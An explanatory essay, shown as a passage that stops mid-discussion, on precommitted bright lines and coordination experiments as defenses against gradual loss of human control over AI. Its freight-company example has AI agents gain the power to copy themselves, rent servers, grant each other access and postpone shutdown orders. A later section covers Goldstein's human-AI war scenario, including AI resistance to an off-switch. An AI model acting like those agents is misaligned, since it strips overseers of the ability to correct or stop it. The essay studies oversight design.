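# Precommitted bright lines as a defense against incremental loss of control to AI

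## What is a bright line, and what is it meant to prevent?

A bright line is a rule fixed in advance whose breach anyone can recognize without weighing the merits of the case. It is one proposed defense against incremental encroachment, a gain made in steps that are each too small to provoke resistance. Some writers on artificial intelligence now describe such encroachment as a way people could lose control of AI systems, meaning they could no longer correct, restrict or shut down the systems on which outcomes depend.

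The common name for such encroachment is salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand, traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut away ever larger parts of their own party, slice by slice. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), attributed the tactic to children. In his example, a parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with only his feet in, so he is not yet "in" the water. If the parent allows that, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades at the same depth, then a little deeper, arguing that since he goes back and forth it all averages out. Soon the parent is telling him not to swim out of sight.

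The parent in this story compares each position with the one just before it, never with the dry bank, and each comparison favors the child. Schelling argued that states have the same problem because most commitments are ambiguous in detail. No government goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. An opponent can exploit that tolerance by flying over the border and calling it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, he flies again, and the trespass becomes a precedent. If the offenses grow gradually, he never has to present the sudden challenge that would bring the promised response. Schelling thought the tactic could fail. He believed that the Soviet Union overplayed it in Cuba, and that a country is harder to exploit this way if it is known to react occasionally when it doesn't have to.

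### Six small permissions

The AI version of this problem does not require an opponent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that many small shifts could together cause humans to lose their influence, without any single leap in what AI can do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, summarizes the harms they describe: people lose their economic role to machines, AI-generated material comes to drive culture, and an efficient AI bureaucracy governs without democratic participation. These are all arguments about what could happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that delegation or dependence alone does not amount to a permanent loss of control, because people delegate decisions all the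 time and keep the means to change the arrangement.

A hypothetical case shows how the steps might look to the people taking them. A freight company uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to maintain its booking software. Over eighteen months, its managers grant the agents six permissions.

1. The agents may draft repairs to the software, and an engineer approves each one.
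2. They may install repairs of under fifty lines of code without approval, because the engineers had been passing nearly all of them unread.
3. They may start extra copies of themselves at night, up to ten, because otherwise someone has to get out of bed to press a button.
4. A monthly budget replaces the limit of ten, and the agents use it to rent servers from an outside supplier. Ten copies had been too few in the December rush.
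5. They may issue access rights to one another, because jobs had been waiting two days for the security team.
6. They may put off an order to shut down until they finish the job in hand, because two abrupt stops had corrupted customers' records.

Every reason on the list is good, but few managers would have approved all six requests at once. With all six approved, the agents now change the company's software, increase their own numbers, pay for their own machines, grant access and decide when a shutdown takes effect.

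A line could have stood before the third step (only a person starts a copy of an agent), before the fifth (no agent grants access) or before the sixth (no agent delays a stop order). The second step is a poor place for one because nobody can say why the limit should be fifty lines of code and not sixty, and the fourth step shows that numerical limits tend to rise. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, an article on how people manage their own bad habits, recommended bright lines and, where possible, limits of kind over limits of quantity. For example, going from no copies to ten is a change in kind, while going from ten to twelve is only a change in quantity. The drawback of a line at the third step is that someone would still have to get out of bed to start a copy.

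### Rules and standards

A bright line is a strict form of what lawyers call a rule, as opposed to a standard, which leaves the decision to judgment in each case. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with two speed laws. Under a limit of 65 miles an hour, only the driver's speed matters. Under a law that requires driving "no faster than is reasonable", a court must also consider the conditions that day. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether the law is given its content before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard.

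The timing matters a good deal for encroachment. "Adequate human oversight" is a standard, and the freight company could have required it in its policy from the first day without clearly violating it at any step. At each request, somebody would have asked whether oversight was still adequate and judged it about the same as the month before.

Many prohibitions that sound firm are really standards. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a supreme rule against AI that causes gross harm or evades legitimate human control, but concedes that nobody can apply such terms mechanically until they are broken down into verifiable sub-rules. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds a similar weakness in AI companies' published safety frameworks. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identifies the right danger but specifies no quantity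 that anyone could enforce consistently.

There is still a reasonable case for standards. As Korobkin explains, a rule takes a lot of work to write, since its drafters must think through many situations beforehand, and that work is most worthwhile when the same dispute comes up repeatedly. Standards do better where the facts vary widely or the right answer changes quickly. For example, a rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting a costly safety device may be sensible one year and wrong the next, once the device has become cheap. These considerations seem to favor standards for AI, which changes faster than most technologies, and where the crossings that worry people most are rare. But they assume that people respond rationally to the law. Korobkin later relaxes this assumption, naming self-serving bias among the things that can affect rules and standards differently. The managers who rule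 on the sixth request depend on the agents they are judging. If their judgment gets worse as their dependence grows, it is better to decide at the start, even if that means forbidding some harmless things.

Lines also have exceptions, which are permitted crossings that leave the line formally in force. An exception need not do harm. In Korobkin's example, a rule that gives a divorcing mother custody unless she is addicted to drugs is more complicated than one without the exception, but a lawyer can still say beforehand how it will apply. But enough exceptions that nobody could have predicted turn a rule into a standard that still has the wording of a rule.

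### Two jobs for a line

A bright line may be a form of precommitment, in which a person restricts their own later choices, or makes some of them less attractive, because they expect to be tempted. The standard example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without being lured to his death by their song. Jon Elster returns to the story in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), two decades after he first used it to analyze self-binding. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) sets out Elster's definition, on which a person commits himself when he acts now to reduce his later options, and when binding himself is easier than holding firm without the binding would be.

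A precommitment can physically prevent an action, as ropes do, or leave it possible but attach a penalty. Schelling's examples include a promise to pay $100 to a political candidate one despises for any cigarette smoked without twenty-four hours' notice. Most bright lines for AI would have to rely on penalties, since a company that has sworn off some step can usually still take it.

Verbeek doubts that ropes or fines are necessary. His Ulysses is an office worker who must pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home and decides beforehand not to go in. Verbeek argues that this decision can bind him because people who plan do not reopen a settled question without new information, and because he has reason to distrust his judgment once he can hear his friends. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting but expects to feel differently soon. Mark should not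 make a vow, because although his older self will want different things, he has no reason to think that self will have worse judgment.

A company that has reached its own line will say that it is in Mark's position, because it now knows its systems better than when it drew the line and what looked dangerous has turned out to be manageable. Sometimes this will be true, but outsiders will find it hard to distinguish the company's claim from Ulysses asking to be untied. AI development also produces new information every month, so a bare resolution would bind the company only weakly, even on Verbeek's own terms.

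Elster later had doubts about applying the story of Ulysses to politics. His friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark but nearer the truth than his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A company or government that proposes a bright line for AI may likewise be trying to bind its rivals.

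A line's other purpose is to help many people know when to act together. A useful concept here is the focal point, an option that people who must coordinate expect one another to choose because it stands out. Schelling drew the idea from games in which players have to match each other's choices without talking, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A focal point has to be conspicuous and usually unique, because having two equally obvious meeting places is nearly as bad as having none.

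A bright line can restrain a company or help other people coordinate their objections, and it can do one without the other. A company's private rule may restrain its managers for years, but if they break it, nobody outside will know there was anything to respond to. A threshold published by campaigners doesn't bind any company, but it may still give employees, regulators and voters a shared moment at which to object.

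### The parts of a complete line

To do either job reliably, a bright line needs a statement of what it forbids, a way to detect a breach, someone who must respond, and a lawful procedure for changing it. At the freight company's third step, for example, the rule might be that only staff may start a copy of an agent. Each morning the safety officer would check the number of agents running against the list of those staff have started. If the two differed, she would shut down all the agents that day, even if work was waiting. Only the board could change the rule, at an ordinary meeting, after ninety days' notice.

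Drafters tend to write only the first of these sentences. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only about half of the prohibitions on particular uses of AI name a mechanism for detecting violations. Responses are weaker still when they depend on a person's willingness to act. The trip-wire in Schelling's account of deterrence avoids this problem because the wire that marks the forbidden ground also sets off the charge. The Forbidden-Boundary Principle has a software counterpart, in which the component that executes actions must not perform any action that a check classes as a serious prohibited act. The safety officer's response is not automatic, and on a busy day she will hear excellent reasons to delay it.

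The procedure for changing a bright line is easy to neglect because it looks like a concession. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who now wants it reversed. His rank doesn't settle the question, since he is captain both times, but a procedure agreed beforehand does. Schelling suggested delay rules, which require notice before a relapse and let the person withdraw the notice in the meantime. With ninety days' notice, a board that wants more copies for the December rush would vote in March, after the rush has passed. If the rules provide no way to change a line, people with a sound reason to move it can only break it, which teaches everyone else that breaking it is acceptable.

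### Capability, behavior and authority

Bright lines for AI can be based on a system's capabilities, behavior, or authority. A capability threshold is defined by what a system can do. For example, a rule might require a developer to add safeguards or hold back a model's release once tests show that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A behavior line is defined by what a system actually does. One example is a ban on unsupervised self-replication, where self-replication means creating a separate, functioning copy of itself without human help. An authority line is defined by which decisions an AI system may make or which offices it may hold, as in a rule that no AI system may order the use of a nuclear weapon.

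These lines also fail in different ways. Developers can test for a capability before release, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* observes that authorities can enforce rules on use only after misconduct or harm. A behavior line has the same drawback, because a breach is easy to identify but by then the copy is already running. An authority line has the advantage that a person normally has to sign the delegation that crosses it. Its weakness is that people can hold authority without exercising it, as at the freight company before the second permission, when engineers had the power of approval but were approving nearly everything unread.

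A capability threshold might not have applied to any of the six permissions. The agents that postpone their own shutdown at the end could run the same model that drafted repairs at the beginning, with no new capabilities and only its permissions changed. Behavior lines and authority lines are more useful against this kind of encroachment.

The freight company could easily have drawn all of these lines in the first month, when nobody there wanted to cross them. Eighteen months later, the agents keep the bookings running, and each further permission would save somebody trouble. Ulysses could rely on his rowers because they could not hear the Sirens' song, but the company's managers, engineers, board and customers are all tempted to give the agents more permissions. Any line proposed for AI should therefore be judged by whether a line fixed now will still stop people once crossing it has become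 attractive.

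## Why would a fixed threshold help people resist together?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein takes an example from Schelling in which a man with six bullets holds off a crowd of twenty. They could overpower him if they all rushed at once, but nobody wants to rush alone. Each person may be willing to act, but has no reason to believe that the others will move at the same moment.

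An engineer who objects to an AI system's growing authority may lose her job if she refuses an instruction alone, but management will probably meet with forty engineers who refuse together. With a threshold fixed in advance, all forty might know when to refuse. A fair amount of theory supports this idea. Some experiments have tested it with real money at stake, and their results are less encouraging.

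### Focal points

Schelling's evidence for focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* came from informally giving people small puzzles and looking at their answers. In one that Goldstein describes, each player silently chooses a number greater than zero, and everyone wins a prize if the choices match. Any number would work, but players tend to choose 1. In 1994, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran a controlled test of such puzzles, in which some subjects answered as they liked and others tried to match a partner. Those trying to match agreed with one another much more often, which suggests that people in this position look for the answer others will expect instead of just naming a favorite.

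Schelling thought that the same skill helps to keep wars limited. In the passages Goldstein quotes, he describes the limits that armies observe as conventional stopping places, which are somewhat arbitrary but easy to recognize, and which people mostly find rather than invent. His examples include rivers, shorelines, parallels of latitude and the difference between nuclear and chemical explosions. An island makes a good stopping place because there would be no particular reason to keep a boundary drawn partway across it or a little way into the mainland. "Except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree", he wrote, and the parent whose child wanted to wade could have held to that edge but gave it up.

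The norm against using nuclear weapons shows how a fixed threshold can sustain itself. Each government expects the others not to use them, and Goldstein points out that a government that expects this does best by holding back too. A small nuclear bomb might do less damage than a large conventional raid, but its use would still end the shared expectation, and no one would need to compare casualties to see that.

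The players in the number puzzle have no conflicting interests, since they all win or lose together. Resistance is harder to arrange because crossing the threshold usually benefits somebody, and the resisters may need that person's help.

### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) uses a game to model the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. A ruler moves first and can leave two groups, A and B, alone, or take from one or both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group always gives something up to challenge him, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join. When the ruler takes from only one group, he gives the other some of what he took.

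The payoffs below come from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which adapts Weingast's game for laboratory use. Each cell lists the ruler's payoff, then A's, then B's.

| Ruler's move | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
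| Takes from A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, shares with A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler takes from A. A's payoff falls from 8 to 2, while the ruler's rises from 6 to 8 and B's from 8 to 9. If both groups challenged him, he would get nothing and they would get 7 each. A would prefer that, but B would lose 2 points by helping A. B earns more by keeping quiet, whatever A does. A can predict this, and challenging alone would only reduce its payoff from 2 to 1, so A keeps quiet too. The ruler has divided two groups that could have stopped him together, and has reduced the total payoff for all three parties from 22 to 19.

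He would gain more by taking from both groups, but that would give them a common interest. Each group now has 2 and would have 7 after a successful challenge. By the table's numbers, a group should challenge if it thinks the chance that the other will join is greater than one in six. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which acting together is best for everyone but acting alone is worse than doing nothing.

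So if the game lasts one round and the players care only about their own payoffs, the ruler always takes from somebody. Weingast's answer was to repeat the game. Suppose each group challenges every transgression, no matter who the victim is, as long as the other group has always done the same. If one group ever lets a transgression pass, the other never challenges again, and from then on the ruler takes from both.

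Under this strategy, when the ruler takes from A, B can keep quiet and get 9 now and 2 in every later round, or challenge and get 7 now and 8 in every later round. The later payoffs are higher after a challenge because a ruler who expects to be left with nothing stops trying to take from either of them. By challenging, B gives up 2 points now to gain 6 in each later round. If B values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff today, the later gains are worth 6d/(1 − d), which exceeds 2 whenever d is more than a quarter, so only a very impatient B would keep quiet.

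However, the same repeated game has another stable outcome, in which the ruler takes from A in every round and nobody challenges him. If everyone expects B to keep quiet, B has no reason to challenge the ruler. A shared definition of transgression can shift expectations toward the outcome in which the ruler holds back.

The ruler might take a tenth of A's harvest and call it a road tax. B, which has received some of the money, finds the explanation plausible. Even if B suspects a transgression, it may doubt that A sees it the same way, and a challenge that A doesn't join is wasted. A sees B doing nothing and concludes that B has abandoned it. If the two groups had agreed beforehand that any levy without a vote of the assembly was a transgression, B could still be tempted by its share. But it could no longer claim to be unsure what had happened, and A would know that B had no such excuse.

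Dragu and Polborn (2021) make a similar argument about the administrators who carry out a government's orders. If laws make clear which acts are legitimate, and everyone knows that everyone else knows this, each administrator can judge what colleagues are likely to do when told to violate someone's rights. On this view, publicizing a law can improve a government's compliance with it. The same might be true of an AI company's staff, since the company would need them in order to cross its lines. They would need to know the line and know that their colleagues knew it, so a threshold in a document that few people had read would not help them much.

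Some of the permissions at the freight company had the same pattern of gains and losses as a divide-and-conquer strategy, though nobody there intended one. When the agents began issuing access rights to one another, the security team lost its authority and every other department got its jobs done two days sooner. A security officer who objected would have been asking those departments to give up a benefit for her sake. If the company had already had a rule that no agent grants access, she could at least have pointed out that they had all accepted it before they had anything to gain from breaking it.

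### Resistance in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had people play this game for money, first without repetition in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007). When the two responders, who represent the groups, could not communicate, rulers left both alone only 7 percent of the time. This rose to 25 to 37 percent when the responders could send each other non-binding messages about whether they intended to resist. If everyone were purely selfish, the messages should have made no difference, since nobody would believe a beneficiary who promised to resist. Evidently some players disliked the transgression enough to give up money to stop it.

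The 2012 paper added repeated play. Its data, some of which come from the earlier study, cover 522 students at one Australian and one American university. They played in groups of three for about fifty rounds, with neutral wording that never mentioned rulers or resistance. The experimenters reshuffled some groups after every round and kept others together for eight rounds, for fifty, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of the treatments shown here, the responders could send each other a one-word statement of intent, hidden from the ruler, before choosing. The table gives average rates after the first twenty rounds. "Joint resistance" means the share of divide-and-conquer attempts that both responders challenged.

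| How long groups stayed together | Ruler transgressed, no messages | Ruler transgressed, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition helped less than Weingast's argument suggests it should. Cason and Mui's explanation is that the ruler also remembers earlier rounds. A beneficiary who challenges him in one round may become his victim in the next, and she cannot be sure that the player she has just helped will return the favor. In the eight-round games where transgression became routine, the beneficiary was the only one to resist in the opening round in nine cases, and the ruler then targeted her in eight of them.

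To test this explanation, Cason and Mui ran a version that randomly swapped the responders' labels each round, so the ruler could not tell who had defied him. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent, a large effect for a change that did not alter anyone's payoffs. This suggests that people who benefit from a crossing will object more readily when they can't be singled out.

The beneficiary's messages mattered most. When only the victim announced an intention to resist, joint resistance followed less than 4 percent of the time. When the beneficiary did too, it followed in 48 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the treatment. A victim is expected to want to resist, but the beneficiary profits by staying quiet, so a statement from the beneficiary gives the victim a much better reason to take the risk.

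Every transgression in these experiments was clear, because all three players saw the ruler's choice and knew what it did to each of them. The subjects already had something like an ideal bright line, yet the rulers still crossed it more than half the time in all but one of the treatments in the table. These results show that a clear breach is not enough to produce resistance when one of the people who must respond benefits from it. They don't show how much worse a blurred line would have been, because Cason and Mui did not test one.

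The responders did much better when the ruler attacked them both. In the first ten rounds, they defeated 69 percent of those attempts. The rulers learned from this, and after the tenth round more than 95 percent of transgressions targeted only one responder. If an AI did something that plainly hurt everyone, people would probably resist with or without a bright line. The line is needed most when the AI's action benefits some of the people who would have to object.

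### A danger point nobody can locate

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) did vary the clarity of the threshold, in an experiment about averting a shared disaster. They had climate change in mind but did not tell their subjects. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to twenty poker chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

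In one treatment the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. An equal share is 15 chips, which costs a player €6. If everyone else buys 15, a player who buys one fewer saves €0.95, after subtracting her share of the return on that chip, but causes every player, including herself, to lose €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat. Buying nothing is also a stable outcome, because no player can reach 150 alone, so the group still has to coordinate on the better outcome. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold. More than half of the players bought exactly 15 chips, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the obvious focal point. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had contributed far less than promised.

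In another treatment, a computerized wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. The group could still guarantee its safety if everyone bought all twenty chips, and each player would then be €14 better off than if nobody bought any. But buying one chip fewer now saved a player €0.95 and raised the probability of disaster by only one percentage point, which cost that player €0.15 on average. Contributions fell to an average of 77 chips per group. Disaster was certain in nine of the ten groups and had a probability of 93 percent in the tenth.

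Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not do the same damage. When the players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the disaster. People can apparently cooperate to avoid a danger of unknown size if they know the threshold that triggers it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how precisely players need to know the threshold. If it can lie anywhere within a range of R chips, holding back one chip adds 1/R to the probability of losing €15, so a player has reason to contribute the last chip only if 15/R is at least 0.95. Cooperation should therefore hold if R is below about 15.8 and break down if it is higher. The results, from ten groups in each treatment, closely fit this prediction.

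| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that fell short still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. No group with a range of 140 to 160 had any chance, although the players knew the threshold to within ten chips. Trust fell along with contributions. Players who knew the threshold used their pledges to tell one another what they would do, but when the range was wide, they used them to coax contributions out of others, and the pledges lost their value.

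Both of these experiments involved a single decision, but real warnings tend to arrive partway through a series of decisions. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute over ten rounds toward a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. At the sixth round, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning improved cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent the disaster.

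Nobody can locate the point where people would lose control of AI with nearly this much precision. The freight company's managers could not have said which of the six permissions would make their agents impossible to control, and perhaps no single one would have. If a group agrees only to stop short of the danger, each member can reason that one more step is probably safe, and will usually be right. The players who faced a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 were in the same position.

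A bright line gets around the problem by putting a known threshold before the unknown one. The managers could not identify the dangerous permission, but they could all have recognized the first time an agent granted access to another agent. A little experimental evidence supports adding such a threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which groups working toward a known final target were modestly more likely to reach it when they also had to reach an intermediate target halfway through the game.

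The drawback is that crossing a line people have drawn brings no automatic penalty. In the chip game, falling short of the threshold automatically cost every player €15. If the freight company crossed its own line on access rights, service would probably get faster and nothing would go wrong that week, so the managers might reasonably conclude that the line had been too cautious. Some person or institution therefore has to impose the penalty. On climate, Barrett and Dannenberg similarly recommend deliberate enforcement where fear of a threshold is too weak to deter. They give the example of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty protecting the ozone layer that restricts trade with countries outside it.

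### When the players want different things

People may not agree on even a conspicuous line with a penalty behind it if some of them would prefer a different one. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that focal points lose much of their power when the players' payoffs differ even slightly. If two people can meet at either of two places, and each would earn a few cents more at a different one, they no longer look only for the place that stands out but also wonder which of them will give way.

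The differences among AI companies are much larger than a few cents. A limit on the size of training runs hurts the company closest to it most, while a limit on what agents may do unsupervised hurts companies that sell agents most. Each company can be expected to see the limit that constrains its rival as the natural place to stop. Disputes over where to draw the lines could therefore leave several plausible candidates. Schelling argued that a focal point should be unique, which suggests that this would be worse than having one mediocre line.

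A focal point also can't create a motive to cooperate where none exists. It can help people settle on one of several stable outcomes, but in the single-round version of the ruler's game, leaving both groups alone is not one of them. Making the transgression more obvious would not lead a self-interested B to resist, because B earns more by keeping quiet either way. Something similar happened with the poker chips when the threshold could lie between 100 and 200. A target of 200 was conspicuous and would have guaranteed everyone's safety, and 29 percent of the players proposed it, but they and their partners still contributed well under half that amount.

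The same question applies to a shared pause among AI companies. If each company would honor a line as long as its rivals did, a clear line could be most of what they need. If each would rather cross it while the others waited, they need penalties first, and a clear line helps mainly by showing when to apply them.

### Lines between people and AI systems

Goldstein is pessimistic that humans and AI systems could coordinate with each other the way people coordinate with other people. He considers future AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to reason strategically. He argues that a war between such systems and humanity would be unusually hard to keep limited, because it would lack many of the focal points that restrain human wars.

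He models the problem as another stag hunt. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. A side should therefore choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies can base that belief on borders, conventions and long experience of one another.

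Goldstein thinks that these supports depend on symmetry. Schelling wrote that an important feature of any limit is whether the other side can answer a breach in kind. Each side in a human war has civilians, so each can expect that if it kills the other's, its own will be killed in return. AI systems may have no civilians, since any general-purpose system could take part in the fighting. They may have no territory either, and their data centers may sit inside human cities, which makes it hard to attack the data centers without harming the cities. The distinction between biological and conventional weapons matters little for a machine that cannot fall ill. Without matching vulnerabilities, neither side can follow the rule of treating others as they have treated you, because neither can say what would count as the same treatment.

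Goldstein also expects compromise to be unusually difficult on some of the lines that people most want to draw for AI, such as a ban on self-improvement or a guaranteed off-switch. These would themselves change the balance of power between the two sides. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker, and so less able to defend any other part of the bargain.

His remedies are meant to create the missing symmetries. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate. Humans could publish a list, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, of which cluster of computers the AI side would lose if a given city were destroyed. Humans could also give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to fight over and stop at. These proposals seem to require a lot just to create a focal point, and the last would give AI systems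 much of the independence that many bright lines are meant to withhold.

Goldstein may also underrate what the two sides would have in common. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well recognize the same stopping places that people do, such as borders and round numbers. But each side must also expect the other to stop there, and it is hard to see why they would if they have never fought or bargained with each other.

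Most of the lines discussed so far do not require an AI system's agreement. A rule that only staff may start a copy of an agent is an understanding among managers, engineers and perhaps a regulator, who share a language and a workplace and can fire one another. The rule can work even if the agents don't find it salient, as long as people notice a breach and can still act on it. This becomes harder as AI systems take over the work of the people who would have noticed. Dragu and Polborn's administrators restrain a government because each can expect the others to refuse an unlawful order, but that restraint may disappear if agents replace the administrators.

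## How does a line give way one exception at a time?

The freight company's managers would probably never vote to abolish a rule that only staff may start a copy of an agent, but they might well suspend it for one night in December, when orders are piling up and the engineer on call has the flu. The rule would apply again the next morning, but everyone would now know that the managers will suspend it for a good enough reason.

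Suppose each such exception brings the company a benefit of 1. The first does 0.2 in harm, because nobody checks what the extra copies did that night. Each later one does 0.2 more harm than the one before, as more of the company's work comes to depend on things nobody checked. The k-th exception then does 0.2k in harm, and n exceptions bring a net gain of n − 0.1n(n + 1).

| Exceptions granted | Gain from the latest one | Total gain |
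|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | +2 |
| 6 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 20 | −3 | −22 |

The company does best if it grants four or five exceptions and stops, which leaves it 2 ahead. If it continues to twenty, which happens with probability p, it ends up 22 behind. Granting the first exception is then worth 2(1 − p) − 22p on average, or 2 − 24p, while refusing is worth 0. Refusing is therefore better whenever p is more than 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. A manager who is 90 percent sure that the company will stop in time should still refuse, even though the first exception is a clear gain by itself.

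The doubtful part of this argument is the sixth exception, which brings a benefit of 1 and a loss of 1.2. A manager who could see that would turn it down, and the company wouldn't need a bright line. So the case for refusing the first exception depends on people having some reason to keep granting exceptions after the loss exceeds the benefit. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh looked for such reasons in law and politics in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He points out that one decision can make another more likely in many different ways, although the metaphor of a slope suggests a single mechanism.

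### Costs that arrive later

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described one of these mechanisms in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when people make it but no longer best when they have to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. It can announce that it will never pay for levees there. But once families have built houses, building levees is better than letting the houses flood, and the families know this beforehand. So they build despite the announcement, and the government then pays for the levees.

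The government in this story is well informed and means well. It reaches a bad result because it judges each situation on its merits as it arises, and other people plan around that. The freight company's sales staff could plan around their managers in the same way. If they expect the managers to allow extra copies in a busy week, they will promise deliveries that require them. By the time the request reaches the managers, refusing it would let down customers.

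A simpler problem is that the person who grants an exception may not notice or bear its full cost. In the example above, a manager who counts only half of the cost will stop at the tenth exception, when the company has a net loss of 1. One who counts only a quarter will see a gain in each of the first nineteen exceptions and expect to break even on the twentieth. He may do this without being reckless, because he expects to have changed jobs before anyone has to sort out what the unchecked copies did.

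### Precedent and changed minds

Some steps make the next one easier. In one of Volokh's examples, a city considers installing street cameras. Voters might reject an expensive system that records everyone and recognizes faces, but accept simple cameras that officers watch live. Once the city has paid for the poles and cables, recording costs little, and some voters who objected to the price of the full system now support adding it, even though their values haven't changed. At the freight company, an engineer would have to write software to let agents start copies on one night in December. After that, anyone could allow it on another night by changing a date.

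Other steps do change people's minds. Few people study the reasons behind a rule, and Volokh argues that people often infer from a rule's existence that its justifications are probably sound. They may then accept further proposals that rest on the same justifications. This effect depends on what people perceive the justification to be, which suggests that the reason a company records for an exception is important. If the managers write down that the engineer was ill, the December exception supports another one only when an engineer is ill, but it supports nearly any further exception if people remember it as the night the agents proved they could be trusted.

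Precedent can influence even people who haven't changed their minds. Suppose the warehouse asks for the same exception that the booking office got. A manager who thinks the first exception was a mistake must either repeat it or explain to the warehouse why its emergency matters less. She may find it easier to grant the exception. If she does, the next department can cite two cases, and its request will look routine.

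People who take a first step often deny that it will lead to a second, and they may be sincere. Volokh quotes a member of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission was mainly concerned that minors could use cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Many people would call that an improvement, but her assurance was still a poor guide to what the commission would do.

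### Do people notice gradual change?

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported that people also tend to miss misconduct that grows slowly, which would strengthen the case for bright lines. In their first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. They could reject the estimate or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. Approval paid them 4 percent of the estimate. One time in ten, the computer checked and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate outside that range. Approving an estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents against an average fine of 50 cents, so participants could gain slightly by approving a figure that was obviously wrong.

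Half of the participants saw estimates near $10 for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The others saw estimates climb by about 40 cents a round to the same level. In rounds 11 through 16, both groups judged identical estimates. Participants who had seen the gradual climb approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for those who had seen the jump.

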